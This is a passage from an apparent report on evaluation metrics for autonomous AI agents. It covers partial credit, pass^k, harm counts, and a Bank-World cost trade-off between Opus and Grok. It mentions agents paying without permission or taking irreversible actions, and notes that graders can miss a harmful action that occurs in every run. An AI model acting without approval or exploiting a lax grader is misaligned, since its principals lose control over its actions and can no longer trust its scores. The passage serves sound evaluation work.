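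Partial credit mainly shows how much work a repair would take. In unattended use, nobody is there to make the repair, so partial credit adds less than it would for a supervised agent. It can also mislead, because an agent that gets further has more opportunities to do something irreversible. Without a hard gate on approvals, an agent that pays without permission and finishes the paperwork can outscore one that stops to wait for permission.

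Pass^k can help a company decide which tasks to delegate, but choosing tasks for their perfect records makes them look safer than they are. If an agent has a 90% success rate on every task and runs each one eight times, it would pass all eight runs on about 43% of the tasks by luck, and it would still fail one in ten future runs on those tasks. An agent can also have a perfect pass^k while taking a harmful action in every run if the grader misses that action.

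Of the four scores, only a separate count of harmful events estimates $p_h$ directly. The Princeton safety score also accounts for severity, but it leaves out detection and reversal. Harm counts need the most data, because the events that matter most are rare, and they miss any harm that nobody thought to look for. They also need to be reported alongside a measure of completed work.

*Bank-World* provides a rough example of how to weigh strict pass rates against violation rates. If redoing a failed task costs $50, Opus's higher strict pass rate saves $3.75 per run compared with Grok. If Opus's 18% violation rate held across all the work, that saving would disappear once the average violation cost more than about $21.
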